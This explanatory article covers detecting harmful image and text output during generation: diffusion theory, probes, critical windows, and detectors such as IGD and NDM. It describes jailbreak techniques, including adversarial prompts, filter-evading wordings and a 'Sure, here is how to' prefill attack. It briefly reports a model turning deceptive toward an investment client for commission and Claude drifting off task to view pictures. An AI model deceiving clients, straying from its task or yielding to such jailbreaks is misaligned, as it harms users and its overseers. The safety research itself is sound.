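# Detecting harmful content inside image and text generators while they generate

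## What does it mean to detect harmful content during generation?

In-generation detection means judging whether the output of an image or text generator will be harmful before that output is complete, using the numbers the generator computes along the way. For images, the usual target is "not safe for work" (NSFW) material, which researchers commonly divide into illegal activity, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, harassment and shocking imagery. For text, the targets also include dangerous instructions, such as directions for making a biological weapon. If the warning comes early enough, the operator can stop the run before anyone sees the result, which also avoids using computing time to finish it.

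### Three places to check

An operator can check the request, the process or the finished output.

Requests are the cheapest to check. A blacklist rejects any prompt that contains a forbidden word, and more capable text filters pass the prompt through a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into classes. Both work from wording alone, and wording is easy to change. Some users write adversarial prompts, requests worded so that a filter misses their harmful purpose; Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, mention misspellings and vague language among the methods. Even a perfect reading of the words would leave a gap, because the words do not settle the result. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, point out that some offensive prompts give safe images in certain models,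 while some harmless-looking prompts give unsafe images under particular random seeds. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator.)

A filter on the finished output checks the actual image or text. Liu and colleagues, whose own detector works during generation, grant that image filters are typically very accurate. But these filters have to wait for the finished image. Liu and colleagues put generating an image and then classifying it at over 10 seconds, compared with about 1.9 seconds for a check at the tenth step of generation. Chat services usually show text as it is generated, so a filter that waits for the whole answer judges it after the user has read it.

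A check during generation draws on the prompt, the random starting point and the particular model together. It can also add little computation, because the generator already computes most of the numbers the check uses. For comparison, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that guarding Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds roughly 25% to running costs. However, a check during generation has to predict whether the output will be harmful, since the output does not exist yet. It also needs access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial service do not have, and a detector fitted to one model's numbers may not work on another's.

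### How a diffusion model makes an image

Diffusion models, the family behind Stable Diffusion and most other text-to-image systems, make images by removing noise. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. In training, a program takes a real image x_0 and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here t is the noise level, from 1 to some maximum T, and ᾱ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as t grows. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000. In their schedule, the image's weight in the mixture falls from about 0.95 at t = 100 to 0.28 at t = 500 and 0.006 at t = 1000, when the mixture is almost entirely noise.

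A neural network takes x_t and t as input and predicts the noise ε. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt, so the predicted noise is ε̂(x_t, t, prompt).

Generation reverses this process. The program starts from pure noise at t = T, uses the network to predict the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. Each pass is a denoising step. Step numbers increase as t decreases, so step 1 is the noisiest.

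At any step one can rearrange the mixing formula, put the predicted noise in place of the true noise, and solve for the image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε̂)/√ᾱ_t

This is the clean estimate, the finished result that the current noise prediction implies. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, built a faster sampler, known as DDIM, directly on it. Each step forms the clean estimate and then mixes noise back in at the next, lower level:

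x_next = √ᾱ_next·x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_next)·ε̂

The next level does not have to be the adjacent one, so the sampler can skip most of the thousand levels. A typical Stable Diffusion run has 50 steps.

The clean estimate is rough early in a run. If noise is added to a real image and the network estimates the original, subtracting one formula from the other shows that the error in the estimated image equals the error in the predicted noise times √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t). On the schedule above, that factor is about 60 at t = 900, which a run of 50 evenly spaced steps reaches after five steps. It falls to 3.4 at t = 500 and to 0.34 at t = 100. Early estimates are still somewhat useful because noise is easiest to predict when the input is nearly all noise. Ho and colleagues tracked the clean estimate over whole runs and saw large-scale features appear first and details last.

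The DDIM sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, while the original method adds some at every step. According to *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026), the starting noise, or initial latent, then uniquely determines the final image, given the same model, prompt and settings. Changing the seed changes this noise. Song and colleagues also found that runs from the same starting noise produce images with similar high-level features even when the number of steps differs. With DDIM, the final image is therefore determined before step 1, but nobody knows how to predict it without doing at least some of the computation.

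Stable Diffusion denoises in a compressed space. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an encoder that shrinks an image to a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels in one pass. All the denoising happens on latents, so x_t in the formulas above is the noisy latent.

The prompt enters through cross-attention. In these layers each region of the latent produces a "query" vector and each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) a "key" and a "value". The layer compares queries with keys, and each region takes in a mix of the values, weighted by how well they match. Stable Diffusion strengthens the prompt's influence further with a technique called guidance. It predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and with an empty one, and uses

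ε̂(empty) + γ·(ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(empty))

where a γ above 1 exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. The prompt therefore leaves its mark on the predicted noise from the very first step, when there is no picture to speak of.

### How a language model writes, and what a probe reads

A language model of the usual kind writes one token at a time. For every position in the text it keeps a hidden state, a long vector of numbers (also called an activation), and passes it through a stack of layers. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) lays out, each layer adds two things to the vector: the result of attention, which brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and the result of a small network that works on the position alone. After the last layer, L, the model turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on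 Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

p(next token) = softmax(W·LN(h_L))

LN rescales the hidden state, the matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats these steps for the next token.

Halfway through generation, a diffusion model has a noisy version of the whole picture, while a language model has finished text for the first half and nothing for the second. Streaming detection scores the text after each new token, using only what the language model has written so far. It cannot read a harmful sentence that the model has not yet written, though it may find signs that one is coming. The two designs are closer in theory than this difference suggests. Ho and colleagues showed that if the "noise" consists of blanking out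 one element of the data at a time, training a diffusion model amounts to training a model that produces the elements one by one. Text diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several denoising steps, are a practical design between the two.

The denoising network in an image generator has layers and hidden states too, with one vector per image region where a language model has one per token. In either case the standard instrument for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a model that stays unchanged. The simplest is linear:

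score = σ(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight from w, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training finds the w and b that give high scores to harmful examples and low scores to harmless ones.

The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which used probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. Belinkov (2021) reviewed later work on the method in *Probing Classifiers* and warned of its limitations. An important one for detection is that a probe will use anything in the hidden state that correlates with the label in its training examples. If all the harmful examples come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, a probe can score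 well by telling the datasets apart.

### Early in time and early in depth

"Early" has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always state which one they use. A warning can be early in time, at a low denoising step or token position, or early in depth, in one of the first layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives each hidden state two indices, one for position and one for layer, which vary independently. For example, a signal in layer 5 of 40 at the 300th token is early in depth but late in time.

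The detector of Liu and colleagues is the reverse case. It runs at step 10 by default but takes its input just before the last cross-attention layer, almost at the end of the network. In their timings, reaching that layer takes 0.117 seconds and the rest of the step takes 0.023, so stopping there saves very little. Skipping the remaining 40 steps of a 50-step run saves about 5.6 seconds. Stopping at an early step or token saves computation because all the layers would run again for each one that follows. Detection at an early layer is mostly of interest for studying how the model works.

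### Labels for prompts and labels for outputs

Researchers need examples labeled safe or unsafe to train or test a detector. A prompt-level label applies to the request, regardless of what the model then produces, while an output-level label applies to the particular image or text.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two images. They ran the same sentence, about a woman tracing her fingers along a man's bare flesh, through the image generator Stable Diffusion XL twice. The image from seed 0 received a safe label in every category, while the one from seed 1 was labelled "sexual". A prompt-level label has to be wrong about one of them, and so does any text filter, because its input is identical both times. The example is borderline, though. Both images show hands, and another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, made the judgements, describing the first as artistic and the second as suggesting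 intimate or potentially sexual themes. Output-level labels are closer to what an operator cares about, but a person or a model still has to judge each output.

Prompts treated as unsafe often produce safe images. I2P is a widely used collection of 4,703 such prompts. When Liu and colleagues generated ten images for each prompt, 82.77% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe image, but only 32.28% of all the images were unsafe. Labelling every image unsafe because of its prompt would therefore be wrong for about two thirds of them, at least by the standards used to label the images in that study.

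Yang and colleagues define their task as detecting whether the generated image contains NSFW content, but their training set uses I2P prompts as the unsafe class and ordinary photo captions as the safe one. A detector can do very well on a test built this way by distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, even if it can't predict what the image will show.

Language models raise the same issue because they usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same request can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.

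### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold the operator chooses. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, which equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

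A good AUROC does not guarantee a useful detector. When Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, a text filter, on a set made half of unsafe prompts and half of harmless captions, it reached an AUROC of 0.89. Its accuracy was only 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that it ranked the prompts well but its threshold was wrong for that set. With the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts, it also flagged 44.5% of the harmless ones.

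Detection is harder on real traffic than on a balanced test because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which would look excellent in most papers. Out of 100,000 requests, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so about 98% of its alarms are false. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for judging whether a detector is fit for production. They instead measure the area under the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

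## When does a generator settle what it will produce?

A detector can predict an output only as far as the generator has already settled it, and this settling often happens suddenly. In image generators, features such as the class of an object or the color of the background tend to become fixed within a few denoising steps. In language models, one or two tokens can decide whether the model refuses or gives a harmful answer. These short periods are called critical windows, after *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024), which proved that diffusion models have them under certain conditions.

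### Adding noise and starting again

The theory rests on an experiment in which noise is added to an image, up to some level t, and a diffusion model then denoises it. If the image shows a brown cat and the noise is light, the same cat comes back with altered details. If the noise is very heavy, the result is a random draw from everything the model can produce. In between, there may be a range of noise levels at which the result is nearly always a cat, but of any color. At those levels, the noisy image still determines "cat" but no longer determines "brown". Generation runs from high noise to low, so a model that produces a brown cat settles "cat" before "brown".

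Li and Chen treat the model's outputs as a mixture of groups and find the two ends of this range. The lower end is the noise level at which noisy brown cats first become hard to tell from noisy cats in general. The upper end is the level at which noisy cats begin to overlap with noisy versions of everything else. For Gaussian groups, the lower end depends on the logarithm of the largest distance from a brown-cat group to any other cat group, and the upper end on the logarithm of the smallest distance from a cat group to a group outside. The range therefore exists when cats resemble one another more than they resemble other things. For groups nested inside larger groups, Li and Chen prove that the model settles on a large group first, then on successively smaller groups within it.

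If this carries over to real images, harmful content becomes fixed at different points in generation. A scene that is violent throughout should become fixed earlier than one that is offensive because of a small symbol on a sleeve.

The proof requires each group to be strongly log-concave, meaning that it has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian. It also requires a perfect denoising network and infinitely small steps.

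### A worked example with two classes

Suppose the finished "image" is a single number x_0. Half of all outputs are harmless, with a mean of −2, and half are harmful, with a mean of +2, and both classes have a variance of 1. The usual mixing with noise moves the two classes closer together without making either one wider. In the noisy value x_t, the means shrink to ±2√ᾱ_t, while the variance of each class stays at ᾱ_t + (1−ᾱ_t) = 1.

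The best detector that sees only x_t simply ranks cases by x_t, since a higher value always makes harm more likely. The difference between a random harmful case and a random harmless one has a mean of 4√ᾱ_t and a variance of 2, so

AUROC = Φ(4√ᾱ_t/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probability of harm given x_t is σ(4√ᾱ_t·x_t), and from this one can also work out how often Li and Chen's experiment would return an output of the original class.

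| ᾱ_t | Denoising steps completed, out of 50 | Best possible AUROC | Restarts that end in the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 16 | 0.61 | 52% |
| 0.1 | about 26 | 0.81 | 65% |
| 0.5 | about 37 | 0.98 | 88% |

The step counts assume evenly spaced steps on the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, and they depend heavily on how far apart the classes are. With class means of ±20 instead of ±2, a detector would reach each AUROC in the table at one hundredth of the ᾱ_t, much earlier in the run.

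No network that sees only x_t can beat these figures, because everything it computes is a function of x_t. A network that also sees the prompt might, because the prompt adds information. A detector can do very well before the outcome is fixed. In the last row, the AUROC is 0.98, but about one restart in eight still ends in the other class.

The table assumes a sampler that adds fresh randomness at every step. With the deterministic DDIM sampler, small steps keep points in order in this one-dimensional example, so a run that starts above zero ends above zero. In a two-class example in *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026), the starting point also determines the class when sampling is deterministic, whereas random sampling leaves the class undecided until a window partway through the run.

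### One theorem for images and text

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, dropped the assumption about the shape of the groups and extended the theory to language models. They treat both kinds of generator as reversing a gradual loss of information. A diffusion model reverses the addition of noise, and a language model reverses the masking of a text's tokens one at a time, from last to first. Restarting a language model then means cutting off the end of its answer and letting it write a new ending. If the remaining text of a story already mentions a cat, the new version will probably be about a cat too, but if the cut falls before the first mention, it could be about a dog.

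Let A be a narrow group of outputs, such as stories about brown cats, and B a broader group that contains it, such as stories about cats. Let t be the amount of information lost, and p_t^A the distribution of outputs from A after that loss. Li and colleagues compare distributions by total variation distance (TV), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, they define two levels:

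T_end = the smallest t at which TV(p_t^A, p_t^B) ≤ ε

T_start = the largest t at which TV(p_t^B, p_t^rest) ≥ 1 − ε²

Here "rest" means everything outside B. Now take outputs from A, degrade them to any level between T_end and T_start, and regenerate. The theorem gives a limit on how far the results can differ from ordinary outputs of B:

TV(regenerated outputs, B) ≤ ε·(1 + max(1, W)/√2)

W is the share of all outputs outside B divided by the share inside B. If B makes up at least half of all outputs and ε is 0.05, the limit is about 0.085, so the regenerated stories are nearly indistinguishable from a random selection of cat stories.

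In the proof, degraded outputs from A and from B differ by at most ε at the chosen level, and processing both in the same way cannot increase the difference. Degraded outputs from B also rarely look like anything outside B, so the model rarely turns them into outputs outside B. A critical window runs from the point where the output could still be anything in B to the point where it belongs to A.

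The theorem requires that each level of degradation depend only on the previous one, and that the generator continue from a degraded output exactly according to its own probabilities. A language model that samples tokens in the ordinary way satisfies both conditions, but a deterministic sampler does not satisfy the second. The model does not have to represent the world accurately, because the theorem concerns only the model's own distribution of outputs. If T_end is larger than T_start, no level lies between them and the theorem covers nothing. Li and colleagues show that this does not happen in several simple models of images and text.

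The theorem is also weak for harmful content when such content is rare, because W is then large. If B is the set of harmful outputs and makes up 1% of the total, W is 99 and the limit becomes 71ε. Lowering the limit to 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.0014, which means the total variation distance must be within about two millionths of complete separation. The true distance may be much smaller than the limit, but the theorem guarantees little about rare outputs until the evidence for them is overwhelming.

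### Jailbreaks and telling tokens

Li and colleagues apply the theory to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give answers it was trained to refuse. Their model divides the possible answers into a safe group and a harmful group, which have the same distribution up to some position in the text. The groups separate over the next k tokens, the critical window, until the probability that the beginning of a harmful answer could also begin a safe one is at most ε. Li and colleagues place this window at the very start of the answer because they assume that safe answers always begin with a refusal.

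The same model covers changes later in a text. The example is an incident that Anthropic described, in which its model Claude switched from writing code to looking at pictures of Yellowstone. The two groups separate when Claude starts searching for pictures.

By Bayes' rule, a single token can sharply change the probability that an answer will be harmful. Each new token multiplies the odds of harm by a likelihood ratio, the token's probability in harmful answers divided by its probability in safe ones. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 99. Five tokens with a ratio of 1.2 each multiply the odds by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, which raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 2.5%. At that rate it would take 26 tokens to pass 50%. But if the sixth token has a ratio of 200, the odds become about 5 to 1 and the probability jumps to 83%. One token earlier, even a detector using the exact token probabilities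 for both groups would have estimated the probability of harm at only about 2.5%.

Experiments on real language models show jumps of this kind. Li and colleagues first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, five sentences to complete, each with a choice of two words. They cut the answers at different points and had the model finish them again, using 10,000 generations. The chance of recovering the original answers jumped at the positions where each choice first appeared, as the theory predicts. This is mostly a check of the method, because the format fixes where each choice appears.

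They then tested Llama and two other small open models, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5, on seven sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. For 400 questions from each set, they cut the model's written reasoning at various points and resampled the rest 100 times. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. On the MATH benchmark, these windows appeared in 42.2% of Llama's answers, 30.2% of Phi's and 16.6% of Qwen's. Answers with a window were less accurate on every set, by up to 73 percentage points. Part of the reason may be that an easy question leads to the same answer every time, so the chance of reaching it is already too high to rise that much.

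*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found similar behavior at single tokens. In some texts, the distribution of possible answers stayed stable until one token, then collapsed onto a single answer. The paper suggests that hidden states might be used to predict these tokens without repeated sampling.

Jailbreaks provide more direct evidence. Li and colleagues put part of the phrase "Sure, here is how to" at the start of Llama's answers to harmful requests and let the model continue. Inserting only a few words steeply raised the rate of harmful answers. Because the researchers supplied these words, the experiment shows that an opening can cause a harmful answer as well as signal one.

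Knowing that a window exists was not enough for Li and colleagues to build a good detector from their theory. Their detector compares the probability of a text under a version of Llama fine-tuned not to refuse with its probability under the normal version. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the ratio of these probabilities, computed on the answer, caught 0% to 10% of cases, depending on the type of jailbreak. A small neural network trained on hidden states caught 66% to 100% of cases across the same types. Li and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model was a poor stand-in for the harmful group. The neural network also had examples to learn from.

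### Timing in a trained image model

In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) measured when EDM, a diffusion model from Nvidia, settles on the class of image it will produce. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes of vehicles and animals. Khilar generated 320 images with a random sampler, paused each at 12 noise levels, and restarted generation 12 times from every pause, for a total of 46,080 restarts. Khilar called an image decided at a given noise level when no more than one of its 12 restarts there ended in a different class, provided the same was true at all lower noise levels.

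In the median image, the model first settled on vehicle or animal, at an ᾱ of about 0.15, and then on the exact class, at about 0.45 (converted from Khilar's noise scale). On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, a 50-step run would reach those levels after about 28 and 36 steps. Text-to-image systems may decide earlier, because this model received no prompt, and a prompt narrows the range of outcomes before step 1. The images were also tiny, and large shapes in bigger images probably survive more noise because they cover more pixels.

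Khilar's study also relates how settled an outcome is to how well it can be read from the noisy image. With a perfect model and a random sampler, the share of restarts that end in a class equals the probability of that class given the noisy image, so an ideal observer would know exactly how far the outcome was settled. A classifier trained on noisy images came fairly close to this ideal on average but had trouble with individual images. It named the right class for 85% of nearly clean images but only 34% at an ᾱ of about 0.06, where guessing would give 10%.

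A less compute-intensive method is to look for the noise level at which a classifier's scores for two classes split into two clusters. It ranked pairs of classes in much the same order as the restarts did, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.88. Its timing was unreliable, though, because putting the same scores on a different scale moved the apparent split by a median factor of 4.5 in noise level. Two studies that use different scales can therefore report different times for the same event.

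For text diffusion models, *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) describes how to locate the critical window without restarts. The method measures how well a noisy text agrees with the model's estimate of the clean text, then subtracts the agreement expected if the clean text were random. Under the paper's assumptions, this difference changes enough around the window to locate it.

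### A prompt switched after one step

Liu and colleagues showed that an image generator can settle some of its content early, and their image detector, Wukong, relies on this. They started Stable Diffusion on a prompt about a girl covered with blood in a bathroom. After one denoising step, they switched to a prompt about a dog on grass for the rest of the run, but the final image still contained blood.

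One such image is enough to show that the first step can leave a lasting trace, but not how often it does. Liu and colleagues present it as an illustration, using a single pair of prompts. Their figure compares the switched run with one that kept the bloody prompt throughout. A run with the same starting noise and the dog prompt from the beginning would have shown how much of the red came from the first step rather than the noise.

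Other experiments suggest that one step is usually not enough to settle what the image will show. Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, switched prompts partway through 25-step runs of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to blend two ideas. When the prompts were very different, switching too early could remove almost all trace of the first from the image. *Conditional Image Generation with Pretrained Generative Model* (2023) found that changing the guiding text for the last 40% of the steps still gave an image that matched the original text.

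*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, from 2,600 prompts in 50-step runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yi and colleagues found, as Ho and colleagues had, that large shapes form first and details last. Their explanation is that random noise is equally strong at every spatial scale, while most of the strength of an image lies in its large, smooth areas, so large shapes stand out from the noise first. The prompt also had most of its effect early. When Yi and colleagues removed it during the later steps, the images changed little and generation took over 25% less computation.

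Together, these studies support looking for a signal early in a run, but not the general claim that the first step settles the content.

### Settled, readable and changeable

The experiments above measure different moments, and much of the apparent disagreement about timing comes from mixing them up.

An outcome is settled when continuing the run undisturbed would almost always lead to it. When that happens depends on how much randomness remains. DDIM, a deterministic sampler, settles everything before step 1, whereas a random sampler using the same network can leave the image's class open for dozens of steps. A language model that always picks the most probable token settles its whole answer as soon as it receives the prompt, while one that samples its tokens may settle it at a particular word.

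An outcome is readable when a detector can predict it well enough from the generator's current internal state. Readability is a matter of degree and depends on the detector. An outcome can become readable long after it is settled, as with DDIM, or before it is settled, because a warning can be useful even when the harmful outcome is only likely.

Whether an outcome can still be changed depends on the intervention. In the run by Liu and colleagues, changing the prompt did not remove the blood, but a stronger intervention might have. An operator who only wants to block harmful images can always stop the run, and so needs only a readable signal. Correcting an output is harder, and acting as early as possible is not always best. In one sample in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (2026), an intervention at time indices 200 to 110 (higher numbers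 mean more noise) changed the image dramatically, while earlier interventions, between 400 and 250, appeared to have much less effect.

Text generators show the same separation. *The Point of No Return* (2026) locates the sentence at which a reasoning model commits to deceiving someone. In one case, a model playing an investment adviser wavers between the client's interest and its own commission, then writes that it should recommend the option with the higher commission. Without intervention, the model continues from there. But a researcher can still alter its hidden states as it writes, and the paper tests this by adding a direction that points from deceptive towards honest text.

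Such interventions, known as steering, do not always work, and it may be possible to tell early when they will fail. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compared hidden states with and without steering over the first few tokens of an answer. A classifier used these comparisons to predict whether the steering would succeed. On concepts absent from its training, its macro-F1 score was around 0.7 out of 1. This score balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged over the possible results.

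## What do the predicted noise and attention layers of an image generator reveal?

Three detectors for Stable Diffusion (IGD, NDM and Wukong) find signs of harmful content within the first ten of 50 denoising steps. IGD and NDM classify the predicted noise. Wukong reads a hidden state near the end of the denoising network, using weights from one of the network's attention layers. The detectors also differ in their training data and in what counts as a correct answer, so their scores are hard to compare directly.

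| | IGD | NDM | Wukong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Predicted noise | Predicted noise | Hidden state before the last cross-attention layer |
| Step, out of 50 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Main generator | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion XL |
| Classifier | Five-layer neural network | Linear rule | Attention layer and small neural network |
| Target | Seven kinds of harm | Sexual content | Seven kinds of harm |
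| Unsafe training data | 1,400 I2P prompts | 500 sexual I2P prompts | About 5,300 purpose-written prompts, ten images each |
| Labels | Prompt-level | Prompt-level | Output-level |

### IGD: the noise at step 5

In-Generation Detection (IGD), a detector by Yang and colleagues, runs Stable Diffusion 1.5 to step 5 and takes the noise that the model predicts there. For a standard 512-by-512-pixel image, this noise is a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers in total. A five-layer neural network uses these numbers to classify the request as safe or unsafe.

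To train this network, Yang and colleagues ran the generator on 1,400 prompts from I2P, all labeled unsafe, and 1,400 captions of everyday photographs from the MSCOCO dataset.

They then tested IGD on two new sets of prompts. The plain set pairs 647 I2P prompts from all seven categories with 647 captions. The adversarial set contains 200 other I2P prompts, all sexual, and prompts from five automated attacks. One attack, SneakyPrompt, uses reinforcement learning to search for wordings that get past a filter but keep the harmful meaning.

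The paper's results section lists an average accuracy of 92.45% over the two sets, while its abstract lists 91.32%. AUROC averaged 0.968. With the threshold low enough to catch 95% of unsafe prompts, the false-positive rate was 26.12% on the plain set and 7.44% on the adversarial set, an average of 16.78%. An operator using the plain set's threshold would block about one ordinary caption in four.

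Attacks are unlikely to make prompts easier to catch, so the difference more likely comes from the choice of prompts. The adversarial set includes the 200 sexual prompts in their original wording, and the false-positive rate on these was already 6%. On the 100 sexual prompts in the plain set it was 26%, even though both groups come from the same part of I2P. With so few prompts, the threshold for catching 95% of them depends on the few with the lowest scores. The false-positive rates for the five attacks were between 6.09% and 8.29%, so the attacks made little difference.

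The false-positive rate also depends on how the prompts are grouped. When Yang and colleagues scored each category of the plain set separately, the rate averaged 19.43%, compared with 26.12% for the whole set. Separate scoring gives each kind of harm its own threshold, but an operator who doesn't know which kind to expect has to use one threshold for everything, so the higher figure is more realistic.

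Yang and colleagues compared IGD with seven text filters. On the adversarial set, IGD's accuracy averaged 93.8%, while GuardT2I, a filter designed for adversarial prompts, reached 65.5%. Their AUROCs were much closer, at 0.980 and 0.962, so GuardT2I's lower accuracy was mostly due to a badly placed threshold. For one attack, P4D, GuardT2I had a lower false-positive rate than IGD at a 95% true-positive rate (4.5% against 7.5%).

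IGD had a larger lead in AUROC on the plain set, scoring 0.963 against 0.888 for OpenAI's moderation service, the best text filter. Part of this lead may come from IGD's training on 1,400 prompts from I2P, the same collection that supplied the plain set.

The approach also works on noise from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, where the average AUROC on plain prompts was again about 0.96. Results for individual categories varied more between versions. For illegal activity, the false-positive rate at a 95% detection rate was 26% on version 1.5 and 58% on version 1.4.

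### NDM: the noise at step 1

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *NDM*, looked for prompts that sound innocent but produce sexual images. One example is "Japanese girl", which can lead to nudity because of biases in the training data. They also cover adversarial prompts, in which an attacker has optimized meaningless strings such as "cdkgdes" to have the same effect. Neither example contains a forbidden word that a text filter could match.

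Their detector uses the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts at the first step, ε̂_1, and computes

score = w·W_ldaᵀ·W_pcaᵀ·(ε̂_1 − μ) + b

Here μ is the average predicted noise over the training examples. The matrix W_pca comes from principal component analysis, which finds the two directions in which the examples vary most, without using their labels. This reduces each example to two coordinates. Linear discriminant analysis, which does use the labels, then finds W_lda, the weighted sum of these coordinates that best separates sexual prompts from harmless ones. This reduces each example to a single number. Training a support vector machine on these numbers gives w and b, which set the cut-off. The detector flags a prompt if the score is positive.

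Every stage is linear, so the whole procedure is equivalent to one weighted sum of the noise values. It has the same form as a linear probe, but its input is the model's output instead of a hidden state.

Sun and colleagues also strengthen the prompt's effect on the noise. They generate images with a guidance scale γ of 7.5 but use 12.5 for detection, which gives more weight to the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. This doesn't require another run of the network, because both predictions at step 1 are the same for any γ.

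The classifier's training data were 500 sexual prompts from I2P and 500 MSCOCO captions. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each method flagged in four test sets.

| Method | I2P (931 prompts) | SneakyPrompt, natural words (200) | SneakyPrompt, made-up words (200) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist | 39.6% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 46.2% | 0.0004 |
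| Latent Guard, a text filter | 30.6% | 21.5% | 31.5% | 78.9% | 6.96 |
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | 41.2% | 52.6% | 42.9% | 69.4% | 12.27 |
| NDM | 93.8% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 96.0% | 0.95 |

These are true-positive rates, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The comparison contains no harmless prompts, but indirect evidence suggests that NDM rarely flags them. When Sun and colleagues ran their full system on 1,000 MSCOCO captions, its images were almost identical as a set to those of the unprotected model, with an FID (a statistical distance between two sets of images) of 0.3. If NDM had flagged many captions, it would have altered their images and the FID would have been much higher. However, captions from the same collection served as the harmless class in training, so this result is only weak evidence about other harmless prompts.

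The I2P figure may be too high because of overlap between training and test prompts. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), a paper on preventing such images, reports that I2P has 931 nudity-related prompts in total. NDM's test set is the same size, so it may include the 500 training prompts. If it includes all 500 and NDM caught every one, then NDM caught about 87% of the other 431. The overlap probably inflated the figure by less than this, because a rule restricted to two directions can memorize little about individual prompts. NDM also did about as well on the adversarial prompts, which come from other sources.

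Of the I2P prompts, NDM flagged 93.8%, but NudeNet, an image classifier, found nudity in the unprotected model's images for only 60.7%. So NDM flagged at least 33% of the prompts even though NudeNet found no nudity in the resulting images, and 93.8% is not the rate at which NDM correctly predicts harmful images. An operator who wants to block risky requests may still accept these alarms, because another seed could give a worse image.

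Sun and colleagues also report how often an attack would succeed if the system refused every flagged prompt. Their figures for the four sets are 6.2%, 4.5%, 6.5% and 4.0%, which are exactly the shares of prompts that NDM missed. They seem to count every missed prompt as a successful attack, even if its image would have been harmless, so the actual success rates are probably lower. For a fifth set, 79 prompts from an attack called Ring-A-Bell, the figure is 5.1%, or four missed prompts.

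### Acting on the warning

NDM can also change the image instead of refusing the request. A language model reads the flagged prompt and writes a "negative prompt" describing the sexual details that the image might contain. In the guidance formula, this text replaces the empty prompt:

ε̂(negative) + γ·(ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(negative))

Each step then pushes the image away from whatever the negative prompt describes.

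The system also adjusts the starting noise. Sun and colleagues generated images from the same sexual prompts with different starting noise and found that some starting points led to nudity much more readily than others. They also found that only one or two tokens in a prompt typically received an attention weight above 0.1, and that in sexual images these were often the explicit ones. For each meaningful token i, they add up its attention weights over the regions where those weights exceed a threshold:

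Sum_i = Σ M_i[x, y], over regions where M_i[x, y] > β

M_i is the token's attention map, and the system calculates β separately for each map. It then changes the starting noise to reduce the largest of these sums, stopping when the sum falls to 70% of its original value or after 30 rounds.

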